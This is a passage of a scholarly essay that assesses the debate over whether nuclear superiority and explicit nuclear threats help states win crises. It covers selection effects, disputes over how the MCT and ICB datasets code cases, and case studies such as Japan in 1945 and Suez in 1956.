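The documents contain some evidence for Kroenig's view. During the Cuban crisis General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to the defence secretary that the United States had the strategic advantage and that "this is no time to run scared". Kroenig regards such private remarks as close to conclusive evidence. Pegahi finds them less convincing, because an American leader cites the American advantage in only one of Kroenig's four quotations about the crisis.

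What the stronger state's leaders felt is also limited evidence, because a president could be terrified of nuclear war, see no use in having more warheads, and still hold out longer than a more frightened opponent. Kroenig's theory depends at least as much on the weaker side, so evidence that Soviet leaders in 1962 paid no attention to American superiority would damage it more. Preble and Ruiz also discuss only the deterrence of nuclear attacks on a state's own homeland, and leave aside the defence of allies, where Kroenig thinks superiority matters most.

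Kargil fits the theory less well. Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir although it probably had material for fewer warheads than India. India drove them back but did not allow its own forces to cross the line, and its army chief later recalled that the nuclear factor never came up in the meetings. Kroenig replies that the theory describes tendencies, and that India, though cautious, was still willing to escalate further than Pakistan. But Kargil is a weak test of the theory if both India's restraint and its determination count as support.

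Statistical evidence on who starts crises is a more serious problem for this view. Because governments can observe the nuclear balance before a crisis begins, states with smaller arsenals should be reluctant to challenge states with larger ones if superiority gives an advantage. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh 2023) tests this with newly compiled data on strategic nuclear forces. Having the superior arsenal did not make a state less likely to face a crisis started by a nuclear-armed opponent. The result held under several measures of the balance.

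Kroenig had already accepted that China in 1969 and Pakistan in 1999 started crises with inferior nuclear arsenals, but treated them as exceptions. Suh's result suggests they were not so unusual. Crises between nuclear states are rare enough that a modest effect could escape notice, but the tenfold advantage Kroenig reports ought to have discouraged some challengers. States with smaller arsenals may enter these crises only when they care a great deal about the dispute, which would make them hard to intimidate.

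## Selection effects, and the view that threats work under rare conditions

If states with smaller arsenals enter crises only when they care a great deal about the dispute, the crises on record do not fairly represent what nuclear weapons can achieve. Governments that cared less may have conceded earlier, and neither the MCT nor the ICB data would include those concessions. Such selection effects could make nuclear threats look weaker or stronger than they are, depending on which states stay out of crises.

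### How selection can distort the record

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state wants something from each of 100 other countries. Sixty of them care little about the matter, and 40 are stubborn. Without nuclear weapons, the state has to threaten all 100, and 30 of the first group and 4 of the stubborn group yield. With nuclear weapons, all 60 in the first group concede as soon as they learn what the state wants, before it threatens anyone. The state then threatens the 40 stubborn countries, and 10 of them yield.

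| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions before any threat | 0 | 60 |
| Threats | 100 | 40 |
| Successful threats | 34 (34%) | 10 (25%) |
| Disputes in which the state gets its way | 34 | 70 |

The weapons have doubled the number of disputes the state wins, and even stubborn targets yield more often than before. Yet anyone who counted only the threats would conclude that the weapons had made threats less effective. The raw success rates in *Standoffs* are likewise lower for nuclear states than for others. This could be because nuclear weapons do not help, or because they help so much that the easy targets give in without being threatened.

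Selection can also inflate the success rate, because threateners choose their disputes too. Suppose no target concedes early, but the nuclear state's leaders recognise 32 of the 40 stubborn targets and threaten only the other 68. All 60 weakly committed targets yield, and so do two of the eight remaining stubborn ones. The success rate is 91 percent, but it would have been 70 percent if the leaders had threatened all 100.

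Downes and Glaser accept that leaders could bias the record of nuclear threats towards success by not making threats they expect to fail. They reply that their question is under what conditions threats succeed, not how often. That is reasonable, but it makes the 30 percent success rate they report a poor guide for a government considering a threat against a target that others have not threatened.

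Selection also makes it harder to tell which advantages matter. Downes and Glaser rely on a 1994 model by the political scientist James Fearon. In the model, each government considers everything it can observe about the other side's strength and interests before deciding whether to enter or stay in a dispute. A target that refuses a much stronger opponent must have some offsetting reason, such as an unusually strong attachment to what the opponent wants. By the time a dispute has escalated, the two sides are therefore about evenly matched overall, and their visible strengths no longer predict which will back down.

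Fearon applied the same reasoning to threats made to protect an ally. If the protector is obviously committed, only a very determined state will challenge it. Fearon concluded that a strongly committed protector's warnings during a crisis should fail more often than those of a less committed one. Downes and Glaser think this goes too far, and expect two determined states to be about equally likely to prevail. On either account, a strong commitment works mainly by discouraging challenges, and the crises on record are the cases where it is least likely to succeed.

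### Attempts to correct for it

Sechser and Fuhrmann considered whether nuclear states' threats failed because those states had picked the hardest disputes. They found that territory or the target's leadership was at stake in 53 percent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 71 percent of other states' demands, so nuclear states were, if anything, asking for less. Downes and Glaser acknowledge that Sechser and Fuhrmann found no evidence in their tests that nuclear states had selected the most difficult cases.

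This is good evidence against the simple explanation that nuclear states did worse because they demanded more. But the subject of a dispute is only a rough guide to how much a particular government cares about it. All 100 disputes in the invented example could be about territory, and the forty that reached a threat would still involve the stubborn targets. Lower stakes also make it easier for the target to comply, but harder to believe that the threatener would fight, let alone use nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser add that Sechser and Fuhrmann did not examine selection in their case studies, which contain the actual nuclear threats.

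Kroenig tried to correct for selection by modelling how states get into nuclear crises, and reports that the side with the larger arsenal still had an advantage. The standard method for this, which Kroenig's article cites, comes from the economist James Heckman. It uses two linked equations, one to predict which pairs of states will have a crisis and one to predict who will win. If the pairs that had a crisis despite a low predicted chance also tended to produce unexpected winners, the method would attribute this to an unmeasured factor that affected both, such as resolve, and adjust the estimate of who wins.

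The adjustment is most reliable when some factor makes a crisis more likely without affecting who wins it. Such a factor is hard to find here. Sharing a border, for example, makes a crisis more likely, but it probably also affects how much each side cares about the outcome. Without one, the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured influences are distributed, and twenty crises are too few to check those assumptions. Kroenig's test therefore makes it less likely that measured differences between pairs of states explain the result, but it cannot account for concessions that governments made before a crisis began.

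Other researchers have found the result fragile for more basic reasons. In a reanalysis of Kroenig's data, Higgins found that winning depended more on whether a state's weapons could survive an attack than on whether it had more of them. But Higgins also warns against drawing strong conclusions, because the sample is small and the answer changes with the choice of statistical model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason for this instability. If nuclear crises work in several different ways, a study's findings will depend on which crises it includes and how it codes them.

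### When one side has far more weapons

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, made selection part of their explanation instead of trying to remove it. A state with a vastly smaller arsenal risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so they expect it to give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. If a crisis between very unequal nuclear states does occur, the weaker one probably believes that losing would threaten its existence, so it will keep raising the risk of nuclear war until the stronger state gives up.

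The earlier figures for critical risk illustrate this. A strong state that wants a concession worth 10 and expects a nuclear war to do it 90 in damage has a critical risk of 10 percent. Its weak opponent expects 990 in damage. If the weak state would lose only something worth 10 by yielding, its critical risk is about 1 percent, and it should concede at once. If yielding would threaten its survival, its critical risk is about 51 percent, and it can outlast the strong state despite expecting far more damage from a war. Only a weak state whose survival is at stake has good reason to enter the crisis.

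Fanlo and Sukin tested this on the ICB crises up to 2010, according to Sukin's summary for the Carnegie Endowment. Nobody knows at what ratio one arsenal becomes overwhelmingly superior, so they tried every ratio. For each ratio, they excluded the crises in which the arsenals were closer in size, and compared how often the superior and inferior sides achieved their goals in the rest. They also controlled for other features of the crises and the states, including whether each state could retaliate after an attack.

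The advantage that Kroenig found appeared only when a small lead in warheads was enough to count as superiority. As the required ratio rose beyond two to one, superiority became associated with failure. Where one side had at least eighteen times as many weapons, roughly the American lead over China in 2023, the weaker side deterred the stronger 82 percent of the time. At fifty to one, the stronger side always failed, with one arguable exception. Fanlo and Sukin repeated the analysis with six ways of coding the outcomes, including one that treated allies as a single side and another that dropped crises without a visible nuclear threat. A large superiority brought no reliable advantage under any of them.

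The evidence that nuclear superiority doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm, because few crises remain in the comparison at the highest ratios of nuclear weapons. The United States had about eight times as many as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, so that crisis is excluded at higher ratios. The 82 percent figure therefore omits the best-known case in which the superior side got much of what it wanted.

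Fanlo and Sukin's explanation also depends on early concessions that the data do not record. If weak states usually gave in before a crisis began, crises between very unequal nuclear states should be relatively uncommon. Suh found that superior states were no less likely to face a crisis started by a nuclear-armed opponent, which fits poorly with this explanation, though that study too had few crises. Downes and Glaser question the assumption that a state's interests grow as its arsenal shrinks, and point out that few of the ICB crises involved compellent nuclear threats.

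In *The downsides of being a nuclear superpower*, an interview published by the London School of Economics, Sukin gives the example of North Korea. The United States has far more nuclear weapons than North Korea but has struggled to deter or coerce it. Sukin explains that leaders of weak nuclear states have to look much more willing to use their weapons than their military strength would suggest. This supports the view that a nuclear threat is most believable when it comes from a state defending itself. It gives a strong state little reason to expect that it can make a weak nuclear state give up something vital.

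### Six conditions and two routes

Downes and Glaser take a third view, between Kroenig's and that of Sechser and Fuhrmann. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats might work in unusual circumstances, such as when the stakes are exceptionally high, but consider these circumstances extremely rare. Downes and Glaser agree that they are rare, but argue that they are the circumstances in which a government would make a nuclear threat. If so, an average over all threats by nuclear states is a poor guide to whether nuclear threats work, because in most of those disputes nobody had a good reason to bring up nuclear weapons.

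Downes and Glaser list six conditions that should make a nuclear compellent threat more credible or the target more willing to yield:

| Condition | What favours the threatener |
|---|---|
| Nuclear balance | It can do much more nuclear damage than the target can |
| Its own vulnerability | Nuclear retaliation would do it little harm |
| Relative interests | It has more at stake than the target |
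| Absolute interests | It has a great deal at stake, whatever the target's interests |
| Norms against nuclear use | Its leaders do not feel bound by them |
| Conventional balance | Its conventional forces cannot get what it wants cheaply |

The nuclear balance here means the damage each side can do, not the number of its warheads. Once each side can destroy the other, having more at stake can still help, but only if the stakes are large enough to justify such a grave risk.

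The other conditions can also depend on the stakes. Leaders who usually respect the norm against using nuclear weapons may set it aside if they are losing a war for their country's survival. Downes and Glaser point out that governments that had publicly supported sparing civilians have attacked them when desperate to win. A state with strong conventional forces may still make a believable nuclear threat if winning with those forces would mean very heavy losses, as the United States expected from an invasion of Japan in 1945.

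These conditions should help predict when governments will make nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser argue that, because of selection effects, the same conditions usually do not predict which threats will succeed. Success depends on whether the target expected the nuclear threat.

If the target expected the threat, it had chances to give way earlier, and targets with little at stake will mostly have done so. The two sides in the remaining crises should be well matched, so Downes and Glaser expect a mixture of successes and failures. The result depends on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares, such as raising the alert level of its nuclear forces. Their main example is the Soviet–Chinese border crisis of 1969.

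A nuclear threat can also surprise a target that did not know about the weapons or had dismissed the possibility of a threat. Japan in 1945 is the clearest case, because its leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. Such a target entered the dispute without considering the nuclear balance, so the threat gives a threatener with a large nuclear advantage new bargaining power. If the threatener's arsenal is similar or smaller, the threat may still show that the threatener cares more about the dispute than the target had realised.

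A target that foresees a nuclear threat may concede before one is made. In another invented example, the target loses nothing by conceding at the start. If it stands firm, it gains 10 if the dispute stays conventional but loses 40 if the opponent makes a nuclear threat, because it would then have to back down in public. If the target thinks a nuclear threat has a 5 percent chance of coming, standing firm is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5, so it stands firm. If it puts the chance at 30 percent, standing firm is worth 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 40, or −5, so it concedes. This target will therefore face a nuclear threat and yield to it only if it underestimated the danger. A target that fully expects the threat and stands firm anyway probably intends to resist.

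Many real cases fall in between. A government may think nuclear war very unlikely at first and grow more worried as a crisis worsens. The more it has already allowed for a nuclear threat, the less the threat should change its mind. Sometimes the threatener joins a dispute late, as the Soviet Union did at Suez. Britain and France had not chosen to confront the Soviet Union, so Downes and Glaser expect all six conditions to affect how a target in their position responds.

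Downes and Glaser's 2026 article keeps this division, but there is little evidence to test it with. They count ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judge that three plausibly succeeded. Two of the successes are among the four threats they classify as surprises, and one is among the other six. One of the two surprise successes, the Cuban missile crisis, has features of both routes. If surprise made no difference, a split at least this favourable to surprise threats would occur by chance one time in three. Downes and Glaser say that only one case followed the full path of repeated escalation by both sides. A prediction of mixed results is also hard to disprove.

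The theory is more useful as a warning about how to read the record. It also implies that when a government announces a nuclear threat long in advance, repeating the threat may do little to change the behaviour of an opponent that has gone ahead anyway. The early warning gives weakly committed opponents the chance to stay out, which is the purpose of deterrence, but those that go ahead have already taken the nuclear danger into account.

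### Concessions without a threat

In the invented example of 100 disputes, most of the benefit of nuclear weapons came from targets that conceded before anyone threatened them. Downes and Glaser know of no major concession made this way, and they think one would be hard to miss. They also doubt that targets make smaller concessions this way, because a target would not expect a state that respects the norm against nuclear use to make a nuclear threat over a minor or moderate issue. The one exception they allow is that a target might concede early because it feared that a severe crisis or a conventional war could turn nuclear by accident, but such a crisis or war would already be on record.

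This reply is fairly strong for nuclear threats in particular. It is weaker for other effects nuclear weapons might have, because a government may concede something out of a general wish to avoid trouble with a nuclear state, and small concessions of that kind would leave little trace. However, Kroenig, Krieger and Noel found that nuclear states make more threats per opportunity than other states, so they evidently do not get everything they want without making threats.

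The political scientists Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2019 that merely acquiring nuclear weapons can bring concessions, an effect they call general nuclear compellence. Once a state has the bomb, any conflict with it could become much more destructive. Its adversaries may offer concessions to improve relations, while its allies may offer more protection so that it never needs to use the weapons. Anderson, Debs and Monteiro expect the effect to be greatest for a state with weak conventional forces and little support from allies, because others can most easily imagine such a state resorting to nuclear weapons.

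Anderson, Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with France, China, Israel and South Africa. South Africa was much stronger than its neighbours and gained little from its bomb. Israel gained more. American arms sales to Israel rose from an average of about $80 million a year in 1960–67 to $1.1 billion a year in 1969–73. They think one reason for the increase was that American officials did not want Israel to have to rely on its nuclear weapons.

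Downes and Glaser object that three of the four cases concern concessions from allies. An ally already has reasons to help, and more protection may serve its own interests, so getting a concession from an ally is very different from persuading a rival to give something up.

The exception is China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, offered to withdraw two-thirds of the American military personnel in Taiwan soon after the end of the Vietnam War. The United States later recognised the government in Beijing and downgraded its relations with Taiwan. Downes and Glaser reply that American leaders had other reasons, including a wish to isolate the Soviet Union, and that Anderson, Debs and Monteiro provide no direct evidence that China's weapons influenced the decision. In a note written on the way to China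 in 1972, Nixon listed reducing the future threat of a confrontation with a Chinese superpower among American aims. But he also hoped for help over Indochina, and the note did not mention nuclear weapons.

Anderson, Debs and Monteiro also suggest that Israel's bomb helped persuade Egypt to make peace. Israel's defence minister at the time recalled Egyptian officials mentioning the weapons during the negotiations. The peace would then be a concession from an adversary, so Downes and Glaser are too quick to treat China as the only such case. But Egypt attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel already had nuclear weapons, and made peace only after that war.

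## Disputes over what counts as a nuclear threat and as a success

Scholars sometimes agree on what happened in a crisis but disagree about whether it was nuclear coercion. Downes and Glaser list the Cuban missile crisis as a nuclear compellent threat because the United States raised the alert level of its forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of coercion in nuclear crises, treats it as conventional coercion because the Kennedy administration blockaded Cuba and threatened an air strike and an invasion. The two works also classify India's pressure on Pakistan in 2001–02 differently. Both descriptions of the Cuban crisis are accurate, so the blockade and conventional threats may account for much of one of the best-known successes of nuclear coercion.

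Disagreements like this run through the statistics, because the MCT and ICB datasets record different things.

| | MCT data | ICB data |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a case | An explicit demand for a material change, backed by a threat of force | A threat to a state's basic values, limited time to respond and a higher risk of fighting |
| Is a coercive threat required? | Yes | No |
| Usual measure of success | The target did what the threatener demanded | The state achieved its basic goals |
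| What it can miss | Implicit demands, deterrence and threats made during wars | Threats that the target obeyed at once or ignored |

Sechser compared the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) and Militarized Compellent Threats (MCT) datasets and found that only 117 of the 435 ICB crises between 1918 and 2001 (26.9 percent) matched an episode in the MCT data. Even that figure is generous, because he counted a match if anyone made a compellent threat at any point in the crisis. Some ICB crises involved no coercive demand, such as the American decision to send aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's surprise attack on South Korea in 1950.

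Sechser's own rules leave out important cases too. They exclude wartime threats, and so omit the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, which Downes and Glaser count as a success. Sechser required explicit demands so that a threat would not count as a failure merely because the target misunderstood it.

In an exchange on Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) and Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) disagreed about which data to trust. Kroenig appealed to convergent validity, the principle that a new measure of something should agree with established measures of it. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that scholars should judge data by how researchers collected them, not by whether the findings look familiar. Convergent validity is a reasonable test when two datasets measure the same thing, but most ICB crises contain no compellent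 threat, so there is little reason to expect these two datasets to agree.

### Crises without a nuclear threat

A case can be included in either dataset without a nuclear threat, and few of the cases contain one. Downes and Glaser looked for nuclear compellent threats in the three main statistical studies. They found them in 6 of the 50 dyads (12 percent) with a nuclear-armed threatener in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. The share was 17 percent in Kroenig's data (about nine of 52 dyads) and 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's (about five of 79).

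Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal include the other cases because they think nuclear weapons affect every crisis involving a state that has them. On this view, a government facing a nuclear power considers all of that power's capabilities, whether or not anyone mentions the bomb. Downes and Glaser trace the idea to Paul Nitze, an American official who wrote in 1956 that the mere existence of atomic weapons would affect all future wars.

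Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree because they think nuclear weapons affect a crisis only if leaders bring them into it, by putting nuclear forces on alert, conspicuously deploying missiles or bombers, or making verbal threats. They kept the cases without such signals because they wanted to test Nitze's claim that the weapons always matter, which can't be tested fairly without them. Downes and Glaser accept this reasoning but drop those cases because they want to know when nuclear threats work.

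A study of all threats by nuclear states could easily miss an effect of explicit nuclear threats. Suppose a nuclear threat raised the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent, and 12 percent of the cases contained one. The average success rate would rise by 0.12 × 40, or about 5 percentage points. The gap between nuclear and other states in *Standoffs* has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so a 5-point rise could go unnoticed. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics are therefore weak evidence about explicit nuclear threats, though they are good evidence against Nitze's claim.

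Downes and Glaser's narrower list also has a drawback. They name twenty important cases that they excluded, eleven of them because the threat was deterrent. But some deterrent threats are meant to prevent conventional attacks, which are also non-nuclear conduct. Their shares of 12, 17 and 6 percent therefore understate how often nuclear threats of any kind appear in the data, and their 30 percent success rate covers only demands for change.

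### Winning a crisis without coercing anyone

In 1964 American aircraft helped carry Belgian paratroopers into the Congo, where they rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, and because the United States had more nuclear weapons, the case supports the theory that nuclear superiority brings success. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union and won no concession from it.

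Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that his critics distinguished too sharply between deterrence and compellence. The Cuban missile crisis looks like compellence if the status quo is the situation after the missiles arrived, but like deterrence if it is the situation before. If scholars cannot settle this for the most carefully studied nuclear crisis, Kroenig argued, they should examine all serious confrontations between nuclear states instead of excluding some as cases of deterrence.

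This is a good reason to include deterrent threats, but it does not justify how the Congo case was coded. The American operation succeeded because the paratroopers reached the hostages. Crediting the nuclear balance would require evidence that the Soviet Union considered intervening and held back because of that balance. This may have happened, but the coding simply assumes that it did.

Whether the ultimatum to Iraq to leave Kuwait by mid-January 1991 succeeded depends on the definition of success. The United States achieved its basic goal, because it and its allies drove the Iraqi army out. But the ultimatum failed as coercion, since a threat is meant to get the result without a fight. Downes and Glaser found no nuclear threat behind the demand to withdraw; the American warning about chemical weapons was separate and meant to deter.

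Sechser deals with this by recording two outcomes. Compliance measures how far the target met the demands voluntarily, and compulsion measures how far a threatener that used force eventually got what it wanted. Kuwait is a failure on compliance but a success on compulsion. A dataset that records only whether the threatener won will tend to make strong states look better at coercion than they are, because they can win the wars that follow their failed threats.

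### How one or two cases change the result

Compliance is hard to code because it requires deciding why a government acted. Sechser does not count a target's change of behaviour as compliance if it happened for reasons unrelated to the threat. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, for example, but he records no success because the threat of force had faded by then. In the MCT data, the British and French withdrawal from Suez in 1956 counts as compliance with Soviet threats, but Downes and Glaser dispute this.

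Suez counts twice because each target is a separate episode. This matters little among all the threats by nuclear states, but a great deal among the six dyads in which Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat. Under the original coding, three of those six are successes, two from Suez and one from Cuba.

| Cases | Original count | Change | New count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 threats by nuclear states listed in *Standoffs* | 10 successes (20%) | Both Suez threats failed | 8 of 51 (16%) |
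| The 6 dyads with a nuclear threat | 3 successes (50%) | Both Suez threats failed | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| The same 6 dyads | 3 successes (50%) | The Soviet threat to China in 1969 succeeded | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Downes and Glaser's 10 nuclear compellent threats | 3 successes (30%) | Each target counts separately | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| The same 10 threats | 3 successes (30%) | Two barely recognisable threats drop out | 3 of 8 (38%) |

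Each of these changes is plausible. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet dispute with China as a failure in their statistics, but according to Downes and Glaser, Sechser and Fuhrmann concede in their case study that the threat achieved a "feeble" success. The two threats that drop out in the last row are an American nuclear alert in 1969, meant to help end the Vietnam War, and a veiled warning to Egypt in 1973. Downes and Glaser themselves say these barely qualify.

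A single dataset entry can depend on several judgements, as the case of Cyprus shows. When fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots in December 1963, Turkey threatened to invade. Suppose a dataset records this as a successful Turkish threat against Britain, which had ruled the island until 1960 and was a guarantor of its independence. The coder must have decided that the target was Britain rather than the government of Cyprus, that Turkey had demanded something Britain could deliver, and that Britain delivered it. Yet the violence continued, and Turkey threatened to invade again within weeks and a third time in March 1964, according to Katsoulas's *Long Crisis, 1963–1964*. Turkey would have had little reason to repeat the threat if the first one had just got it what it wanted.

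If that entry were one of the 16 successes among the 69 threats by non-nuclear states since 1945, recoding it as a failure would lower their success rate only from 23 to 22 percent. But it would matter much more in a comparison of nuclear-armed and other targets, because Britain had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not. Kroenig complained that in some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's models, threats worked better against targets with nuclear weapons. States seldom threatened such targets, so one doubtful success could account for much of such a result.

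Kroenig's data are sensitive too. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that states with nuclear superiority won only about half of their crises. Kroenig replied that this differs from a coin toss because often neither side achieves its goals. The superior side won 53 percent of the time (about 14 of 26 dyads) and the inferior side 15 percent (about 4 of 26). The ratio is about three and a half to one, far below the tenfold advantage in the 2018 book.

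The Berlin crisis of 1961 provides several of those wins. Sechser and Fuhrmann describe it as a Soviet victory over the United States, Britain and France. The Soviet Union had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States but more than Britain or France, so splitting the crisis into pairs produces two victories for the superior state and one for the inferior. But Britain and France relied on American protection. If the American arsenal is counted for all three Western states, the Soviet Union was inferior in every pair. By my calculation from the figures above, the superior side's wins then fall from 14 to 12 (46 percent) and the inferior side's rise from 4 to 6 (23 percent), which narrows the gap from about 38 percentage points to 23.

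Sechser and Fuhrmann report that the effect of superiority disappears once they allow for alliances in this way. Kroenig objects that allies do not always act together. At Suez the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw, so it would be absurd to credit them with the American arsenal. Kroenig instead removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector, and the main result held. Each side has a good example. Adding allies' weapons together makes sense for Berlin but not for Suez, so a rule that always or never does so will misdescribe one of the two cases.

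They also disagreed about counting each pair from both sides. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared this to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. Kroenig answered that one side's result does not determine the other's, since both can fail, and offered a count by crisis instead. At least one superior state achieved its goals in eleven of the twenty crises (55 percent), and at least one inferior state did in four (20 percent). This still favours Kroenig, but with so few cases the result is sensitive to coding errors.

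### The historians' objections

The historian Francis Gavin joined the argument in 2014, criticising both 2013 articles in a forum run by H-Diplo, an online network for diplomatic historians. In his final response, *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, Gavin (2014) complained that the statistical methods could not explain the most dangerous nuclear confrontation in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1962. It was little comfort to him that they could explain disputes over Haiti or El Salvador, where nuclear weapons may have played no part. He was more interested in the outliers among nuclear crises than in the average.

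Gavin also doubted that a crisis should be treated as a single observation. Kennedy had almost two weeks to learn and adapt in October 1962, and might have chosen very differently if he had had to decide on the first day. The nuclear balance was the same throughout, so it cannot explain a difference between those choices.

In a passage Gavin quotes, Narang (2014), a political scientist who took part in the forum, argued that qualitative methods are much better suited to finding causal mechanisms in nuclear security. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser, opponents a year earlier, defended statistical methods in a joint reply. They accused Gavin of relying on the most important example and called qualitative methods "particularly ill equipped for assessing causality". They also argued that outsiders cannot always check historical research, and that a lack of evidence in the archives does not prove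 that nuclear weapons had no influence.

Gavin pointed out that all three had used case studies in their own work to examine causes. Sechser and Fuhrmann later studied nineteen episodes in their 2017 book, which gives some support to the historians' position. But case studies do not remove the coding problem. A historian who concludes that Britain left Suez because of American pressure is making the same judgement as someone who codes the nuclear threat as a failure in a dataset, though readers can more easily see and dispute the historian's evidence.

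Debs, in a commentary on the forum, thought the new statistical studies had focused too much on method and too little on theory, history and politics. Sechser and Fuhrmann had answered critics of their case selection with a statistical correction that assumes the period after 1945 affected how often states made threats but not how often the threats worked. That assumption is doubtful because the same period brought new alliances and stronger norms against conquest. Debs argued that the choice to make a threat is the central issue and deserves more than a robustness check.

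### What agreed coding rules would have to specify

A common set of rules would need to define a nuclear threat. An alert, a missile test and a leader's remark may all qualify, but the rules must also specify whether the target has to notice the signal and connect it to a demand. They would also need to set the date used to define the status quo. Sechser uses the material situation when the threat is made, which is consistent but not neutral. He cites Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's objection that American threats against China in the 1950s looked deterrent to the United States but compellent to China, which saw them as forcing it to accept a divided country. Recording deterrent and compellent threats under separate labels would let researchers test whether the distinction matters.

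The rules would also have to define what counts as one observation: a crisis, a threat, a target or a pair of states. The table of recounts shows that this choice alone can change a success rate from 30 to 19 percent. Where allies are involved, coders would need evidence from that crisis about which states' nuclear weapons backed which allies.

Coders would need to record more about each outcome than victory: what the target did, how much of the demand it met, whether the threatener used force, how long the compliance lasted and what else could explain it. They would also need to state how confident they are in any other explanation, because a yes or no would hide the doubts about Suez. The Cuban crisis would have separate entries for the blockade, the threatened invasion and the nuclear alert, along with what each side gained.

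*Introducing ICBe* (Douglass 2024) describes a dataset that breaks the ICB project's crisis narratives into individual events. With such records, researchers could apply several definitions to the same crisis and report how much the answer changes, though they would still have to decide which definition to use.

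## The explicit nuclear threats of 1945 to 1991, case by case

Explicit nuclear threats are few enough, under any definition, to examine one at a time. The table below lists the ten explicit compellent threats that Downes and Glaser count. They do not claim that the nuclear threat was the only reason for any of the three successes.

| Threatener and date | Target | Demand | Nuclear signal | Did the threat succeed? |
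|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Warning of more atomic attacks after Hiroshima | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1956 | Britain, France | Stop the attack on Egypt and withdraw | Letters hinting at rocket attacks | No. Both withdrew, very likely for other reasons |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | More than 20 nuclear tests; nuclear missiles in East Germany | No |
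| Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | About 50 nuclear tests | No |
| United States, 1962 | Soviet Union | Remove the missiles from Cuba | Second-highest state of alert | Yes |
| Soviet Union, June 1969 | China | Return to border talks | Bombers practising attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites | No |
| Soviet Union, August 1969 | China | Return to border talks | Asking other governments how they would react to a strike on those sites | Yes |
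| United States, October 1969 | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Secret worldwide nuclear alert | No |
| United States, 1973 | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Note about two nuclear powers clashing in Egypt | No. Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons |
| India, 2001–02 | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | No. Compliance was minimal and brief |

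The threat to Japan differs from the rest because President Truman issued it after a nuclear attack, the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Three days later the United States bombed Nagasaki, and on the same day the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. Historians still disagree about whether the bombings or the invasion did more to bring about Japan's surrender. The Japanese cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened in favour of surrender. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to say what moved Hirohito most, but they think the atomic bombings played at least a significant part.

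### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, Britain and France began bombing two days later, and their paratroops landed on 5 November. That day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet. *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956) reproduces much of the correspondence.

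Bulganin asked Eden what position Britain would have been in if stronger states had attacked it, and remarked that some countries could do so with "rocket weapons" instead of ships or aircraft. His letter to Mollet mentioned only "modern and terrible means of destruction". Both letters declared that the Soviet Union was determined to use force to "crush the aggressors", but neither said that it would fire rockets at anyone. The only operation they described was a naval and air campaign alongside the United States and other members of the United Nations, which the White House called "unthinkable".

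The British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire the next day, so some people understandably credited the letters, but Britain was also running out of dollars. In *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, Boughton (2001) explains that the Bank of England was selling its dollar reserves to hold the pound at $2.80. The bank feared that if the reserves fell below $2 billion, markets would expect a devaluation. Britain needed American support to stop the losses, but the United States opposed the invasion.

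This pressure began before the Soviet letters arrived. According to The Spectator (1996), the finance minister, Harold Macmillan, told the cabinet on 30 October that Britain might have to rely on American economic help and should not alienate the United States more than necessary. The losses then sped up. On 2 November the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for an American resolution demanding a ceasefire and withdrawal.

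The American government kept up the pressure after the ceasefire because it also wanted the troops out of Egypt. On 22 November, in a telegram that appears in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, Macmillan complained to the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, that the losses had become much worse since the intervention. According to Boughton, Humphrey's position was that help would come once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Reserves fell by $279 million in November, which The Spectator (1956) called unprecedented for a single month. On 3 December, four weeks after the rocket letters, Britain announced that it would withdraw, and Humphrey immediately backed a $1.3 billion package from the International Monetary Fund.

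The run on the pound does not directly explain why France stopped. Boughton notes that speculation against the franc was unimportant. But Britain, France's partner in the campaign, had just given up, and France would have had to continue against American opposition. Mollet did not answer Bulganin until 8 November, and then expressed doubt that "menaces" would help to bring peace.

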